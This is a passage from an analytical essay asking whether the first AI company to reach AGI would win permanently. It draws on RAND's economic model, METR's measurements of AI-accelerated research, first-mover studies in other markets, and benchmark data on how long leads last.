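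The charge is more convincing for some parts of the plan than for others. Expensive audits do favour large companies, but a speed limit that applies only at the frontier works against the leaders, who have to slow down while everyone behind them catches up. Self-interest could also explain the plan whether Anthropic was ahead or behind. Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei published his essay, so a cynic could say that it wanted to protect its lead. But thezvi reports that Anthropic struggled against OpenAI that summer, so a cynic could equally say that it wanted to slow the race because it was losing.

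### Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI

Anthropic's S-1, which became public on 26 October, is a useful test of consistency because misleading investors can get a company into serious legal trouble. Its warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" is weaker evidence than it sounds, because risk warnings protect a company from lawsuits and Anthropic included 93 pages of them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The business plan is more revealing. By thezvi's reading, it depends on recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals without it. Six weeks earlier, Amodei had written that companies should pursue recursive self-improvement "very carefully, if at all".

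The two positions are compatible if Anthropic would like everyone to hold back but thinks it would lose too much by doing so alone. So it is fairly likely that Anthropic's leaders sincerely fear both the technology and falling behind in it, which is closer to the decisive-prize belief than anything in the other companies' conduct. There is little sign that they would give up Anthropic's position because of the danger. Some of their staff have gone further. Axios reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September and accused both it and OpenAI of racing towards superintelligence. Resigning when a company is about to sell its shares to the public is costly, which is evidence that the concern is sincere.

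OpenAI's spending makes it very likely that its leaders expect an enormous prize, but is weak evidence of whether they expect to be the only winner. Its record on danger is mixed. The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of ‘sobering’ AI* points out that on 3 September Altman said the next models would be "sobering for everybody", and that four days later Axios published an interview in which he called this the best time in the world to start a company. Those statements could both be true, but his welcome for outside evaluators is harder to square with an accusation from Alex Bores, a New York legislator, that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. OpenAI may prefer a single federal law, which Altman said he would welcome, but it could also get rid of voluntary evaluators more easily than compulsory ones.

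The evidence doesn't show whether Google sincerely holds this belief. Hassabis endorsed a slower pace without giving anything up, and Google has plenty of ordinary reasons to build data centres.

Musk's conduct suggests that he doesn't sincerely hold the belief. He has warned for a decade about what would happen if the wrong people controlled AI, yet SpaceXAI is renting computing power worth about $37 billion a year to Anthropic, one of its main competitors. He may have decided that SpaceXAI is too far behind to win, or he may just want the money. But if he believed that the first company to reach AGI would make all the others irrelevant, it would be very strange to rent chips to a competitor.

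## Models of how a lead in AI could become permanent

A lead in AI becomes permanent if being ahead helps a company get further ahead faster than its rivals can catch up. Most arguments for a permanent lead rely on recursive self-improvement, learning from deployment, or reinvesting income in hardware.

In recursive self-improvement, a lab uses its best model to find better training methods, then uses those methods to train a model that finds the next improvements sooner. A rival with a weaker model takes longer to find each improvement, so it keeps falling further behind.

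Learning from deployment can extend a company's lead even if AI does no research. A company with a better model attracts more users, sees where the model fails on real tasks, and trains the next version to fix those failures. The improved model then attracts even more users.

A leading company can extend its lead by reinvesting its revenue. It earns more than its rivals, so it can buy more chips, serve more customers and train larger models, which bring in still more revenue. A rival might know exactly how the leader's model works but be unable to afford to build one like it.

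### How rivals catch up

Copying an idea is usually easier than discovering it. Gwern points out in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* that the first AGI would show everyone else that AGI is possible and, increasingly, how to build it. Rivals could then borrow, steal or imitate it.

Anthropic evidently worries that other developers could copy its methods. In November 2026, METR, the outside evaluator that Amodei named in his essay on pacing, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. According to the study, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that publishing the details risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*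 (2026) reports.

Researchers also take methods with them when they change jobs, which is how Anthropic began. Someone who steals a finished model gets the result of the research without having to understand it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites analysts who think espionage could make any country's advantage short-lived.

A rival can also use distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. The rival, which may be a paying customer, sends the leader's model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. The leader can prevent this by keeping its best model in-house, but then it gives up the income and lessons from selling it. The three mechanisms are therefore harder to combine than they seem, because self-improvement works best in secret and the other two need customers.

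A chip shortage slows a leader that has more good ideas than it can test or more customers than it can serve. But the shortage can also protect the leader if its higher income lets it buy new capacity faster than anyone else.

### RAND's equations

RAND's model of decisive economic advantage, which the economist Tobias Sytsma published in February 2026, puts these forces into one set of equations. It compares two economic blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks four gaps between them:

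- x, the gap in the quality of their technology
- z, the gap in how widely they have deployed AI
- h, the gap in hardware
- y, the gap in income per person

The gaps are on a logarithmic scale. Zero means that the blocs are level, 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means that it has a hundred times as much. RAND gives the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, which then fades. After that, the gaps change each year as follows:

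- Change in x = λx·x + β·z
- Change in z = ρ·x + λz·z − τ·(z − h)
- Change in h = μ·y + λh·h

The three λ terms describe how each gap changes on its own. A negative λ means the gap shrinks because the follower copies the leader and catches up, and a positive λx means better technology produces still better technology, which is recursive self-improvement. β is learning from deployment, ρ is how much deployment increases when technology improves, and μ is reinvestment. The τ term applies only when the leader wants to deploy more AI than its hardware allows, in which case h also replaces z in the first equation.

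The income gap y depends on technology, deployment and ordinary capital such as factories. If investment responds quickly, y equals x + z, or x + h when hardware is scarce.

When hardware is plentiful, the blocs converge only if both of these conditions hold:

1. λx + λz < 0, meaning that the gaps in technology and deployment, taken together, tend to shrink by themselves.
2. λx × λz > β × ρ, meaning that this shrinkage is stronger than the loop between deployment and technology.

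Suppose λx and λz are both −0.2, so each gap would shrink by a little under a fifth every year on its own, and their product is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, which is less than 0.04, so the follower catches up. If they are both 0.3, their product is 0.09, which is more than 0.04, so the leader pulls away even though the example includes no self-improvement.

When hardware is scarce and investment responds quickly, the conditions for convergence become λx + λh + μ < 0 and λx × (λh + μ) > β × μ. In one of RAND's examples, all three λ terms are −0.15, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. The gap would widen with plentiful hardware, because 0.0225 is less than 0.08, but it closes with scarce hardware, because 0.015 is more than 0.01. If μ doubles to 0.1, the gap widens even with scarce hardware, because 0.0075 is less than 0.02. A chip shortage therefore protects the follower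 only as long as the leader can't buy enough chips to overcome it.

### Where the self-improvement number comes from

Most of RAND's results depend on λx, and there is no historical record of AI improving itself from which to estimate it. RAND calculated the highest value it would consider like this:

1. AI software has been doubling in efficiency about every six months, which is a growth rate of about 1.4 a year on the logarithmic scale.
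2. If AI automates the research, software progress becomes about four times as fast. The extra progress is 3 × 1.4 = 4.2 a year.
3. Only half of software progress improves the general quality of technology, which leaves 2.1.
4. Only a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader after others have copied what they can, which leaves about 0.53.

In one line, this is 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4 ≈ 0.53 a year, which RAND rounds down to 0.5.

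The quarter in the last step matters most for the decisive-prize belief, because it is the share of the advantage that the leader can keep to itself. RAND assumed this figure "for simplicity". If the leader kept only a twentieth, the result would be about 0.1.

The calculation also doesn't quite fit RAND's equation. In the calculation, the leader gains about 0.5 a year however far ahead it already is, but the equation multiplies 0.5 by the current gap, so a bigger lead grows faster. If the leader's technology starts out 10% better than the follower's, and we ignore the equation's other terms, gaining 0.5 a year would make it about 160 times better after ten years. RAND's equation would make it more than a million times better, although it predicts a smaller lead for the first few years. The largest gaps in RAND's results therefore partly reflect how RAND used this number.

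### What happened in the simulations

RAND ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, drawing the uncertain numbers at random from wide ranges. The table gives the results for its shortest and longest head starts, with investment that responds either quickly or slowly:

| Head start | Investment | Follower converges | Gap widens, but less than hundredfold by year 20 | Hundredfold income gap by year 20 |
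|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

In RAND's model, a longer head start made a hundredfold gap more common but hardly changed how often the follower caught up. This follows from the equations, in which the size of the lead has no effect on whether it grows. If the conditions for convergence fail, even a lead of one afternoon eventually becomes very large. The model leaves out luck, which in real research could let a follower overtake a leader that was only slightly ahead.

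Self-improvement was present in 96% of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, and these runs took about ten years on average to reach it. In all but two of the remaining runs that reached the gap, the main cause was reinvestment in hardware.

These percentages are shares of the combinations of numbers that RAND chose to sample, not probabilities that a lead in AI will become permanent. RAND drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62% of its draws were positive, and every positive value makes the gap widen whatever the other numbers are. With the same facts about AI, a range from −0.50 to 0.30 would have made self-improvement much rarer.

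RAND also drew β and ρ from 0 to 1 because it had no evidence about either. If both are 0.5, their product is 0.25, more than twice the strongest natural shrinkage RAND allowed (λx × λz = 0.108). So a typical draw would widen the gap even without self-improvement, if hardware were plentiful. The gap usually widened slowly, and only 82 of the roughly 1,500 runs without self-improvement reached a hundredfold gap.

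RAND then tested whether a follower could still stop the leader from pulling further ahead once the leader was five times as rich. The strongest response combined tight controls on the leader's access to chips with other limits on its growth. Among runs that would otherwise have reached a hundredfold gap, it prevented that gap in 11.5% of those with self-improvement and 92.8% of those without, though the second figure rests on only about 82 runs. The first figure is less surprising given that the response reduced λx by only 0.06, which leaves a value of 0.3 or 0.5 well above zero.

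The simulations are still useful for comparing the mechanisms. In this model, reinvestment and learning from deployment can make a lead permanent by themselves, but this usually takes decades, and a determined follower can interrupt the process. The belief that the first company to reach AGI will win quickly, with nobody able to stop it, therefore depends on AI improving itself.

### From blocs to companies

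The blocs in RAND's model have separate workers, customers and savings, while AI companies hire from the same pool of researchers, buy chips from the same suppliers and sell to the same customers. Ideas should therefore spread faster between two companies in San Francisco than between two rival economies, and the leading company would probably keep less than the quarter in RAND's model.

Reinvestment is probably weaker between companies too, because a company that is behind can pay for hardware with investors' money instead of its own income, as OpenAI did when it was far behind Google. But investors can give up on a company, and a company can go bankrupt in a way that an economic bloc can't.

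Learning from deployment might or might not make a lead permanent. Customers can move to a better model within weeks, which would give the leader many new users to learn from. But they can also use two companies' models at once, so that both companies learn from them, and they can leave just as quickly if the follower gets ahead.

An intelligence explosion also doesn't have to produce a winner. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) extends a model of the feedback loop to several research organisations and finds that if they share improvements, progress across the whole field can become self-amplifying even when no single organisation's progress is. The companies would then accelerate together.

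Even if two labs kept their improvements to themselves, they could run the same process four months apart and stay four months apart. As in Bostrom's argument, the leader might have a far better product at any given moment, but the follower would catch up if progress later slowed. To stay ahead permanently, the leader has to use those four months to do something the follower can't repeat.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

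In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, and it put the figure for February at under 1% (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). But Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Leading a quarter of the work also needn't make the whole company a quarter faster, because the remaining tasks can hold up the rest if they take as long as before.

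The pace of progress is better evidence. Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a technical report published with the model in September, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, put the speed-up at 1.7 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

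METR's study got a higher number because it included models that Anthropic hadn't released. Over 11 weeks, METR looked at internal test scores, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. It found that scores on Anthropic's main index of capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, though *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

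The estimate is uncertain. Lorica reports that different ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times. The index mostly measures tasks with answers that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster. Progress can also jump for other reasons. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures by April, and attributed it to reasoning models, which several labs had.

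Staff estimates suggest a far larger effect but are much less reliable. In informal polls on Slack, employees using Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR considered this very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in its February risk report, because of the survey's small sample and question framing. If everyone were 12 times as productive, it would be strange for the company to be only twice as fast.

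AI systems working without people have achieved less. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that picks the low-hanging fruit and leaves the rest to people. METR tested six models on a training program that people had already made 33 times faster through 82 improvements. The models started near the end of that process, each with a budget of up to $10,000, and made only small contributions, according to The Decoder. At Anthropic, people still direct the research and mostly use AI as an assistant, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

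A company can do research twice as fast with AI's help without being anywhere near an intelligence explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when progress would keep accelerating even if a lab got no additional researchers or computing power. Their basic condition is a + b × c > 1, where:

- a is the percentage change in the rate of new discoveries when algorithms are already 1% more efficient. It is low if good ideas are getting harder to find.
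- b is the percentage increase in the rate of discoveries when AI is 1% more capable.
- c is the percentage increase in AI's capability when algorithms are 1% more efficient.

Suppose a is 0.2, b is 0.9 and c is 0.8. Then a + bc is 0.92, so AI speeds up its own development but the effect gradually fades. If AI becomes more useful for research and b rises to 1.1, the total is 1.08 and the acceleration sustains itself. In this model, a machine able to design better machines might not cause an intelligence explosion, because each improvement could make the next one harder to find. I. J. Good thought such a machine "unquestionably" would cause one.

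Cunningham and colleagues estimate that self-sustaining acceleration would require each additional point on Epoch's index of AI capabilities to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They put the actual figure at around 9% since the launch of coding agents. Over ten points, 9% compounds to a 2.4-fold increase in productivity, and 15% to a fourfold one. The 9% estimate relies on engineers' reports of their own productivity, so it is too high if they exaggerated. But the figure has been rising, and in July two of the researchers wrote in a note for METR (2026) that the calibration was "very loose" and that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

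The loop is probably running, but the best available estimate is that it isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself. It could also weaken if AI lacks the judgement to choose good research questions, or if labs run short of data or of chips for experiments. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident about this. Anthropic redacted its analysis of the possible bottlenecks.

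Whether Anthropic has sped up more than its rivals also matters for the decisive-prize belief. METR's estimate of the speed-up falls to 1.4 times when it includes other labs' models, possibly because those labs are accelerating less. But METR had access to unreleased models only at Anthropic, and its estimate for Anthropic rose when it added them. If the other labs also have better models that they haven't released, the difference may be smaller than it appears.

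### "Then what?"

Gwern asks people who want the United States to beat China to AGI what they would do with a one-year lead. The United States could sabotage China's AI programmes, try to get rival AGIs banned, share the technology, or simply enjoy faster economic growth until China catches up. Gwern suspects governments would choose something easy and end up facing a rival AGI, having gained little from getting there first.

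A company has even fewer options. Sabotaging competitors is a crime, and competition authorities might stop it from buying them. If it licenses its AGI to other companies, it gives away much of the advantage. If it sells the product until its competitors catch up, it earns a year of high profits, which is a first-mover advantage but not a decisive one.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether winning the race would let anyone dominate the losers. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countries could protect their nuclear deterrents with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. RAND describes a decisive economic advantage as a capacity for dominance, whether or not the leader intends to use it.

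Growth alone could make a lead permanent, without the leader sabotaging its rivals. RAND gives an example in which the leader is a hundred times as rich as the follower and spends a tenth of its income on hardware. The follower would have to spend its entire income for ten years to match one year of the leader's investment.

But the leader has to become that rich before its head start runs out. If it grows 10% faster than its rival for one year, it ends up 10% richer. To become a hundred times richer in a year, it would have to double its income relative to its rival's about every eight weeks. Over 20 years, it would need to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster, which is much easier to imagine, but it would have to stay ahead for most of that time while others try to copy it.

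This reply therefore works only if the lead already lasts a long time or self-improvement is extremely fast. A company that expects extremely fast self-improvement can answer Gwern that it would spend the year using its AGI to build the next model, and keep that model secret. If the company expects ordinary growth, it has no such plan and would be taking risks for a year of higher profits.

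## Studies of first movers in other markets

Studies of other markets support the claim that leads last much better than the claim that the first company gets them. In 1983 the magazine *Advertising Age* looked up 25 brands that had led their American markets in 1923, among them Kodak cameras and Gillette razors, and found that 19 still did. But when Golder and Tellis (1993) traced 12 of those markets back to their beginnings for *Pioneer Advantage*, they found only one, vegetable shortening, in which the lasting leader had also been the first to sell. (The magazine had chosen unusually stable markets, so an ordinary lead is probably shorter.)

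The belief that the first company to reach AGI wins depends on two claims, that the lead will last and that the first company to arrive will get it. If a later company usually gets the lead, there is no reason to hurry, even if the lead lasts for sixty years.

### Where an advantage could come from

In the early 1980s, business schools and consultants told companies to be first almost as a matter of course, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*. Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery, who had argued about the idea over lunch at Stanford, then reviewed the evidence for it. In *First-Mover Advantages*, Lieberman and Montgomery (1988) described three ways in which a pioneer, the first company to sell a new kind of product, could protect itself:

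- It can keep a technological lead, through patents or through what it learns by making the product.
- It can take scarce resources, such as good locations or the best suppliers, before anyone else does.
- It can win customers who later find it costly or risky to switch.

Followers have advantages of their own. They can free-ride on the pioneer's spending and wait until it is clear which technology works and what customers want. A change in technology can let them enter the market, and the pioneer may be too inflexible to respond. One of Lieberman and Montgomery's examples was Matsushita, a Japanese electronics company nicknamed *maneshita denki* ("electronics that have been copied"), which generally let Sony innovate and then relied on its own skill in manufacturing and marketing.

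Ten years later, in *First-Mover (Dis)Advantages*, Lieberman and Montgomery (1998) concluded that being first affects a company's market share, but that the effect varies greatly between products and fades with time. Price and advertising had stronger effects, so a late company could overtake a pioneer that lacked the resources to use its early start. They suspected that the advantages of following might be as important as those of leading.

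### Pioneers who described themselves

The early statistical studies found a much larger advantage for pioneers. Robinson and Fornell (1985) used a database in which businesses described their own histories. Golder and Tellis report that the pioneers among the 371 consumer-goods businesses in that study had an average market share of 29%, compared with 17% for early followers and 12% for late entrants. Urban and colleagues (1986) used a different database and estimated that the second brand to enter a market gets 71% of the pioneer's share and the third gets 58%.

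By Urban's figures, the pioneer among three brands has a market share of about 44%, the second brand 31% and the third 25%. If the 100 units of profit in the earlier race were split this way, coming first would be worth about 13 units more than coming second. That difference is a good reason to hurry, but it is much smaller than the 100 units at stake when the winner takes everything. So even the studies most favourable to first movers describe an advantage that rivals can survive.

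The data also had serious problems. In Robinson and Fornell's database, 52% of businesses said they had been "one of the pioneers", including several that competed in the same market. Both databases covered only companies that were still operating.

Golder and Tellis also point out that when Robinson and Fornell controlled for product quality, price, advertising and the number of competitors, the effect of being first became slightly negative, though not significantly so. Being first may still help. If a company has a better product because it started early, controlling for quality removes part of the advantage that the study is trying to measure.

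### Who was really first?

Golder and Tellis drew on 450 articles and 125 books, looking for accounts from the time when each market was forming, rather than asking companies about their own past. They covered about 500 brands in 50 product categories, and had enough information to calculate how the pioneers had done in 36 of them. They also tracked the "early leader", the company with the largest share when the market began to grow quickly.

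| | Self-described pioneers in the earlier database | Pioneers in Golder and Tellis | Early leaders in Golder and Tellis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | Not counted | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 29% | 10% | 28% |
| Still led the market | Almost half | 11% | 53% |

The self-described pioneers look far more like the early leaders than like the real pioneers. Golder and Tellis suspected that many successful companies had come to remember themselves as first. For example, Trommer's Red Letter was on sale 14 years before Miller Lite, which Urban and colleagues treated as the first light beer. MITS was selling a personal computer before Apple, which many people think pioneered the product.

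A made-up example shows how this can make pioneers appear to have an advantage they don't have. Suppose there are ten markets. The pioneer survives with a 20% share in five of them and fails in the other five, so the average pioneer's share is 10%. A researcher who can study only surviving companies leaves out the five failures and gets an average of 20%. Now suppose that in each market where the pioneer failed, a later company with a 40% share mistakenly believes it was first. The researcher counts these five companies as pioneers too and gets an average of 30%, three times the true figure.

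Leaving out the failed pioneers raises pioneers' average market share in Golder and Tellis's data from 10% to 19%. Earlier studies found a share of about 30%, and Golder and Tellis attribute most of the remaining gap to companies wrongly labelled as pioneers.

Early leaders entered 13 years after the pioneer on average, or five years in markets that began after the Second World War. Golder and Tellis credit these companies' success to spotting an opportunity and spending heavily on it. Remington-Rand sold the first mainframe computer, a Univac, in 1951. IBM entered the market two years later and was dominant by 1955.

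### Objections to the historical study

The results depend on what counts as a new product. Golder and Tellis classed Xerox as a follower in copying machines, behind 3M's Thermofax. Lieberman and Montgomery replied that Xerox could equally be called the pioneer of plain-paper copiers, since the Thermofax needed coated paper. But if researchers define each product narrowly enough, every leader becomes the pioneer of something, and no evidence could count against the claim that being first is an advantage. Defining AGI by the lasting advantage it brings creates the same problem.

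The word "failed" is also too harsh. Golder and Tellis used it for any brand that stopped selling in its category, and a critic quoted by the Los Angeles Times (1996) objected that many start-ups disappear because their owners sell them at a profit. Golder and Tellis had already conceded that some failed pioneers may have earned a good return.

VanderWerf and Mahon (1997) analysed 90 tests from 22 published studies to see how the researchers' methods had affected the results. They looked at four choices: measuring success by market share, picking industries that might favour pioneers, ignoring differences in companies' abilities, and leaving out companies that had failed. Lieberman and Montgomery report that, in this sample, a study that made all four choices had a 99% chance of finding that pioneers did better, compared with 8% for a study that made none of them.

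Leaving out failed companies had no significant effect by itself, which counts against part of Golder and Tellis's explanation. But nearly all the studies relied on accounts of the past that tend to omit failures, so VanderWerf and Mahon may have had few studies without this problem to compare them with. *The Role of Industry Dynamics in the Persistence of First Mover Advantages* (Gomez, Lanzolla and Maicas, 2016) cites the same meta-analysis as evidence that pioneers have an advantage, because 54 of 66 tests found one. Both readings can be right if most studies find an advantage and most use methods that make one easy to find.

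Lieberman told UCLA Anderson Review that he now thinks "on balance, first-movers don't do well". In his view, researchers still haven't solved the problem of counting pioneers that went out of business.

### Profits as opposed to market share

Boulding and Christen (2003), in *Sustainable Pioneering Advantage?*, found that pioneers won more customers than later entrants, but that their higher costs more than offset this gain in the long run. Pioneers earned more profit at first, but less after about 12 to 14 years.

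Going first could still pay, because money earned early is worth more than money earned later. Suppose a pioneer earns 1 unit a year more than its rival for 13 years and 1 unit a year less forever after. If it discounts future profits at 10% a year, the early advantage is worth about 7.1 units today and the later shortfall about 2.9, so going first is worthwhile even though the pioneer ends up behind. Companies can therefore have a sound reason to rush without believing that the lead will last.

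Boulding and Christen also found three conditions that favoured pioneers and together could make their profit advantage permanent: customers who learned little, a strong market position and patent protection. *The Impact of Leadtime and Years of Competitive Rivalry* (Huff and Robinson, 1994) studied surviving brands in 34 categories of frequently bought consumer goods and found that pioneers did better when the next company took longer to arrive. Even so, the second company had closed the gap after a little more than two decades.

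### Fast markets and fast technology

Two business researchers, Fernando Suarez and Gianvito Lanzolla, tried to explain why some pioneers last and others don't. They argued in 2005 that much depends on how quickly the market and the technology change. A digest of the argument in Zawya (2005) gives four cases:

| | Technology changes slowly | Technology changes fast |
|---|---|---|
| Market grows slowly | The best chance of a lasting lead, as with Hoover's vacuum cleaners | Years of losses while rivals arrive with better technology, so only a very rich company can hold on |
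| Market grows fast | A lasting lead is possible for a company with strong resources, as with Sony's Walkman | The pioneer is highly vulnerable, as Netscape was with its web browser |

Some of the examples are a little awkward. By Golder and Tellis's reckoning, Panasonic sold a personal stereo nine years before Sony did. The digest also names Gillette as a first mover in safety razors, but a company called Star had been selling them for 27 years. (Relabelling the winners is evidently a hard habit to break.)

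Suarez and Lanzolla developed the theory in *The role of environmental dynamics in building a first mover advantage theory* (2007), and Gomez and colleagues tested it using data from 1998 to 2008 on 65 mobile phone companies in 19 European markets. The industry's move from second-generation to third-generation networks during those years reduced the pioneers' advantage in both market share and profits, and fast market growth reduced their advantage in market share. This is better evidence than most of the literature offers, because it is clear which company entered each market first.

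Bohlmann, Golder and Mitra (2002), in *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage*, found that pioneers had lower market shares and failed more often in markets where later companies could build their products with better technology. Pioneers also did worse where customers cared most about quality, but better where customers cared about variety.

In their book *Fast Second* (2005), Constantinos Markides and Paul Geroski used this kind of evidence to advise large companies to let smaller ones explore a new market, then move in when a dominant design begins to emerge. A dominant design is the version of the product that most buyers will settle on. Lieberman gives similar advice to industry giants, but he thinks a small start-up's only good option is to go first, at least in some niche. He also thinks entering late is probably a bad goal for anyone.

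### Does frontier AI meet the conditions?

Of the three sources of advantage, scarce resources fit frontier AI best. A lab that signs long contracts for chips and electricity leaves less for everyone else. But the lab that can pay for those contracts needn't be the one that had the best model first, and rivals sometimes rent out what they have, as in SpaceXAI's deal with Anthropic. Skilled researchers are scarce too, but Lieberman and Montgomery doubted that a company could keep an advantage in staff, since employees can leave.

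Employees who leave also weaken a technological lead, but copying is rarely cheap. The economist F. M. Scherer cites a survey by Levin and colleagues (1987), which found that in 86% of industries, duplicating a major unpatented product cost more than half of what the first company had spent on research. If the same is true of AI, a follower would still have to spend more than half of a very large sum, which would keep out poor companies but not Google or Meta.

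Switching costs are the weakest of the three for now because the market is growing so fast. If the number of customers doubles every year, a company that had locked in every customer two years ago would still have to compete for three-quarters of today's customers. Altman's plan for a personal AI that knows its user for a decade could work much better once growth slows.

Social networks are harder for a rival to displace, because each user makes the service more valuable to the others. A chatbot doesn't become much more useful to someone when their friends use it too, unless its maker learns a great deal from their conversations. Even in businesses with strong network effects, the winner is often a follower. UCLA Anderson Review counts Google, Microsoft and Facebook among the followers, although people often give their markets as examples of winner-take-all.

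Frontier AI otherwise belongs in the category that is worst for first movers in Suarez and Lanzolla's table, where the market grows quickly and the technology changes quickly. Customers care a lot about quality, and a lab that trains its model later can use newer chips and methods. Rivals also tend to arrive within months, far sooner than the five or thirteen years that separated pioneers from early leaders. If AI were an ordinary industry, these studies would give little reason to expect the first company to stay ahead.

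OpenAI and Anthropic might be better compared to the early leaders in Golder and Tellis's study, since they have spent heavily to build a market that is now growing quickly. More than half of those early leaders kept their position. That would be a reason to expect OpenAI and Anthropic to do well as large companies, but it wouldn't show that the first of them to reach AGI will beat the other.

### Is AGI different from diapers?

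Someone who holds the decisive-prize belief can reply that these are the wrong markets to look at. The company that made Chux, the first disposable diapers, didn't get better at inventing diapers by selling them, and Pampers entered 11 years later and took over. New technology usually lets followers in, but the first company with AGI could use its product to find that technology before its rivals did. If an intelligence explosion takes a year, a follower that needs five years to get going will miss it.

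The 11% in Golder and Tellis's study may be a poor estimate of the chance that the first company to build AGI will keep its lead. The study's 36 categories include canned milk, chewing gum and dandruff shampoo. Unlike these products, an AGI might be able to design its own successor, so the pioneers' weaknesses may not carry over to the company that builds it.

If the history of shampoo doesn't apply to AGI, it isn't evidence for or against the belief that the first company to reach AGI wins. A believer who sets this history aside has to rely on models such as RAND's, and RAND had to assume what share of a leader's faster progress the leader keeps to itself.

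That share also determines how far the reply succeeds. In markets that began after the Second World War, the typical pioneer led for five years. If AGI made research and imitation ten times as fast for every lab, that lead would shrink to six months. If only the leader got faster, followers might never catch up. So anyone who believes the first company to reach AGI wins also has to explain why rivals with nearly as good an AI wouldn't speed up nearly as much.

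The reply is also about a company that already has AGI, or something close to it. Until AI does most of the research, labs are selling a product in a fast-moving market, and the evidence from other markets applies to them. If reaching AGI takes a new method, a company that leads with the old one could be in the same position as the mobile pioneers when third-generation networks arrived. A believer can accept this and still think the first company to reach AGI will win, but today's lead is then a poor guide to which company will get there first.

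## Market and capability data on how long AI leads last

Between March 2024 and June 2026, no AI model stayed the best for four months. This is evidence against the claim that leads last, at least the kind companies have had so far. But companies have kept the lead for longer than their models have, and the same three companies keep taking it from each other. The data are much stronger evidence against a single winner than against a small group that nobody else can join.

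### Seven weeks at the top

The Epoch Capabilities Index is probably the best single measure of who is ahead. Benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, stop distinguishing the best models once those models get nearly everything right, so the research organisation Epoch AI combines many of them. For each benchmark, it fits a curve that predicts a model's score from its general capability, so easy old tests and hard new ones can both help place models on one scale. GPT-4, from March 2023, scores about 126, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024.

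GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. From then until June 2026, Epoch AI counted 17 models that took the top spot. Of these, the median model held it for about seven weeks, and OpenAI's o1 held it longest, at 98 days.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* described this as 17 changes of lead, but some were from one OpenAI model to another. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before o1 replaced it, so the company led for 194 days in a row. By Epoch's scores, OpenAI also led from 11 December 2025, when GPT-5.2 Pro passed Google's Gemini 3 Pro, until at least June 2026. A company's lead can last about six months, roughly four times as long as the median model's.

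The second run rested on very small margins. In June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, a difference equal to about a week of progress at the recent pace. Epoch also revises old scores as it adds benchmarks. In its May version, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro led for two weeks in February and March, which would have broken OpenAI's run. Epoch counts a change of leader even when the increase is well within the margin of error, and notes that several leads would be longer if it counted only significant changes. Some of the 17 changes were probably closer to ties, which wouldn't support the claim that leads last either.

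The competition was just as close in November 2026. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a different composite, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* shows that the leader depended on the task. Fable 5.2 beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 69.9% to 65.5% on a coding test, with Carbon third, but Carbon beat Fable 5.2 by 53.9% to 51.4% on business workflows. OpenAI then released another model, and its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claimed a 5.5-point lead over Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work.

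### How long before anyone can have it

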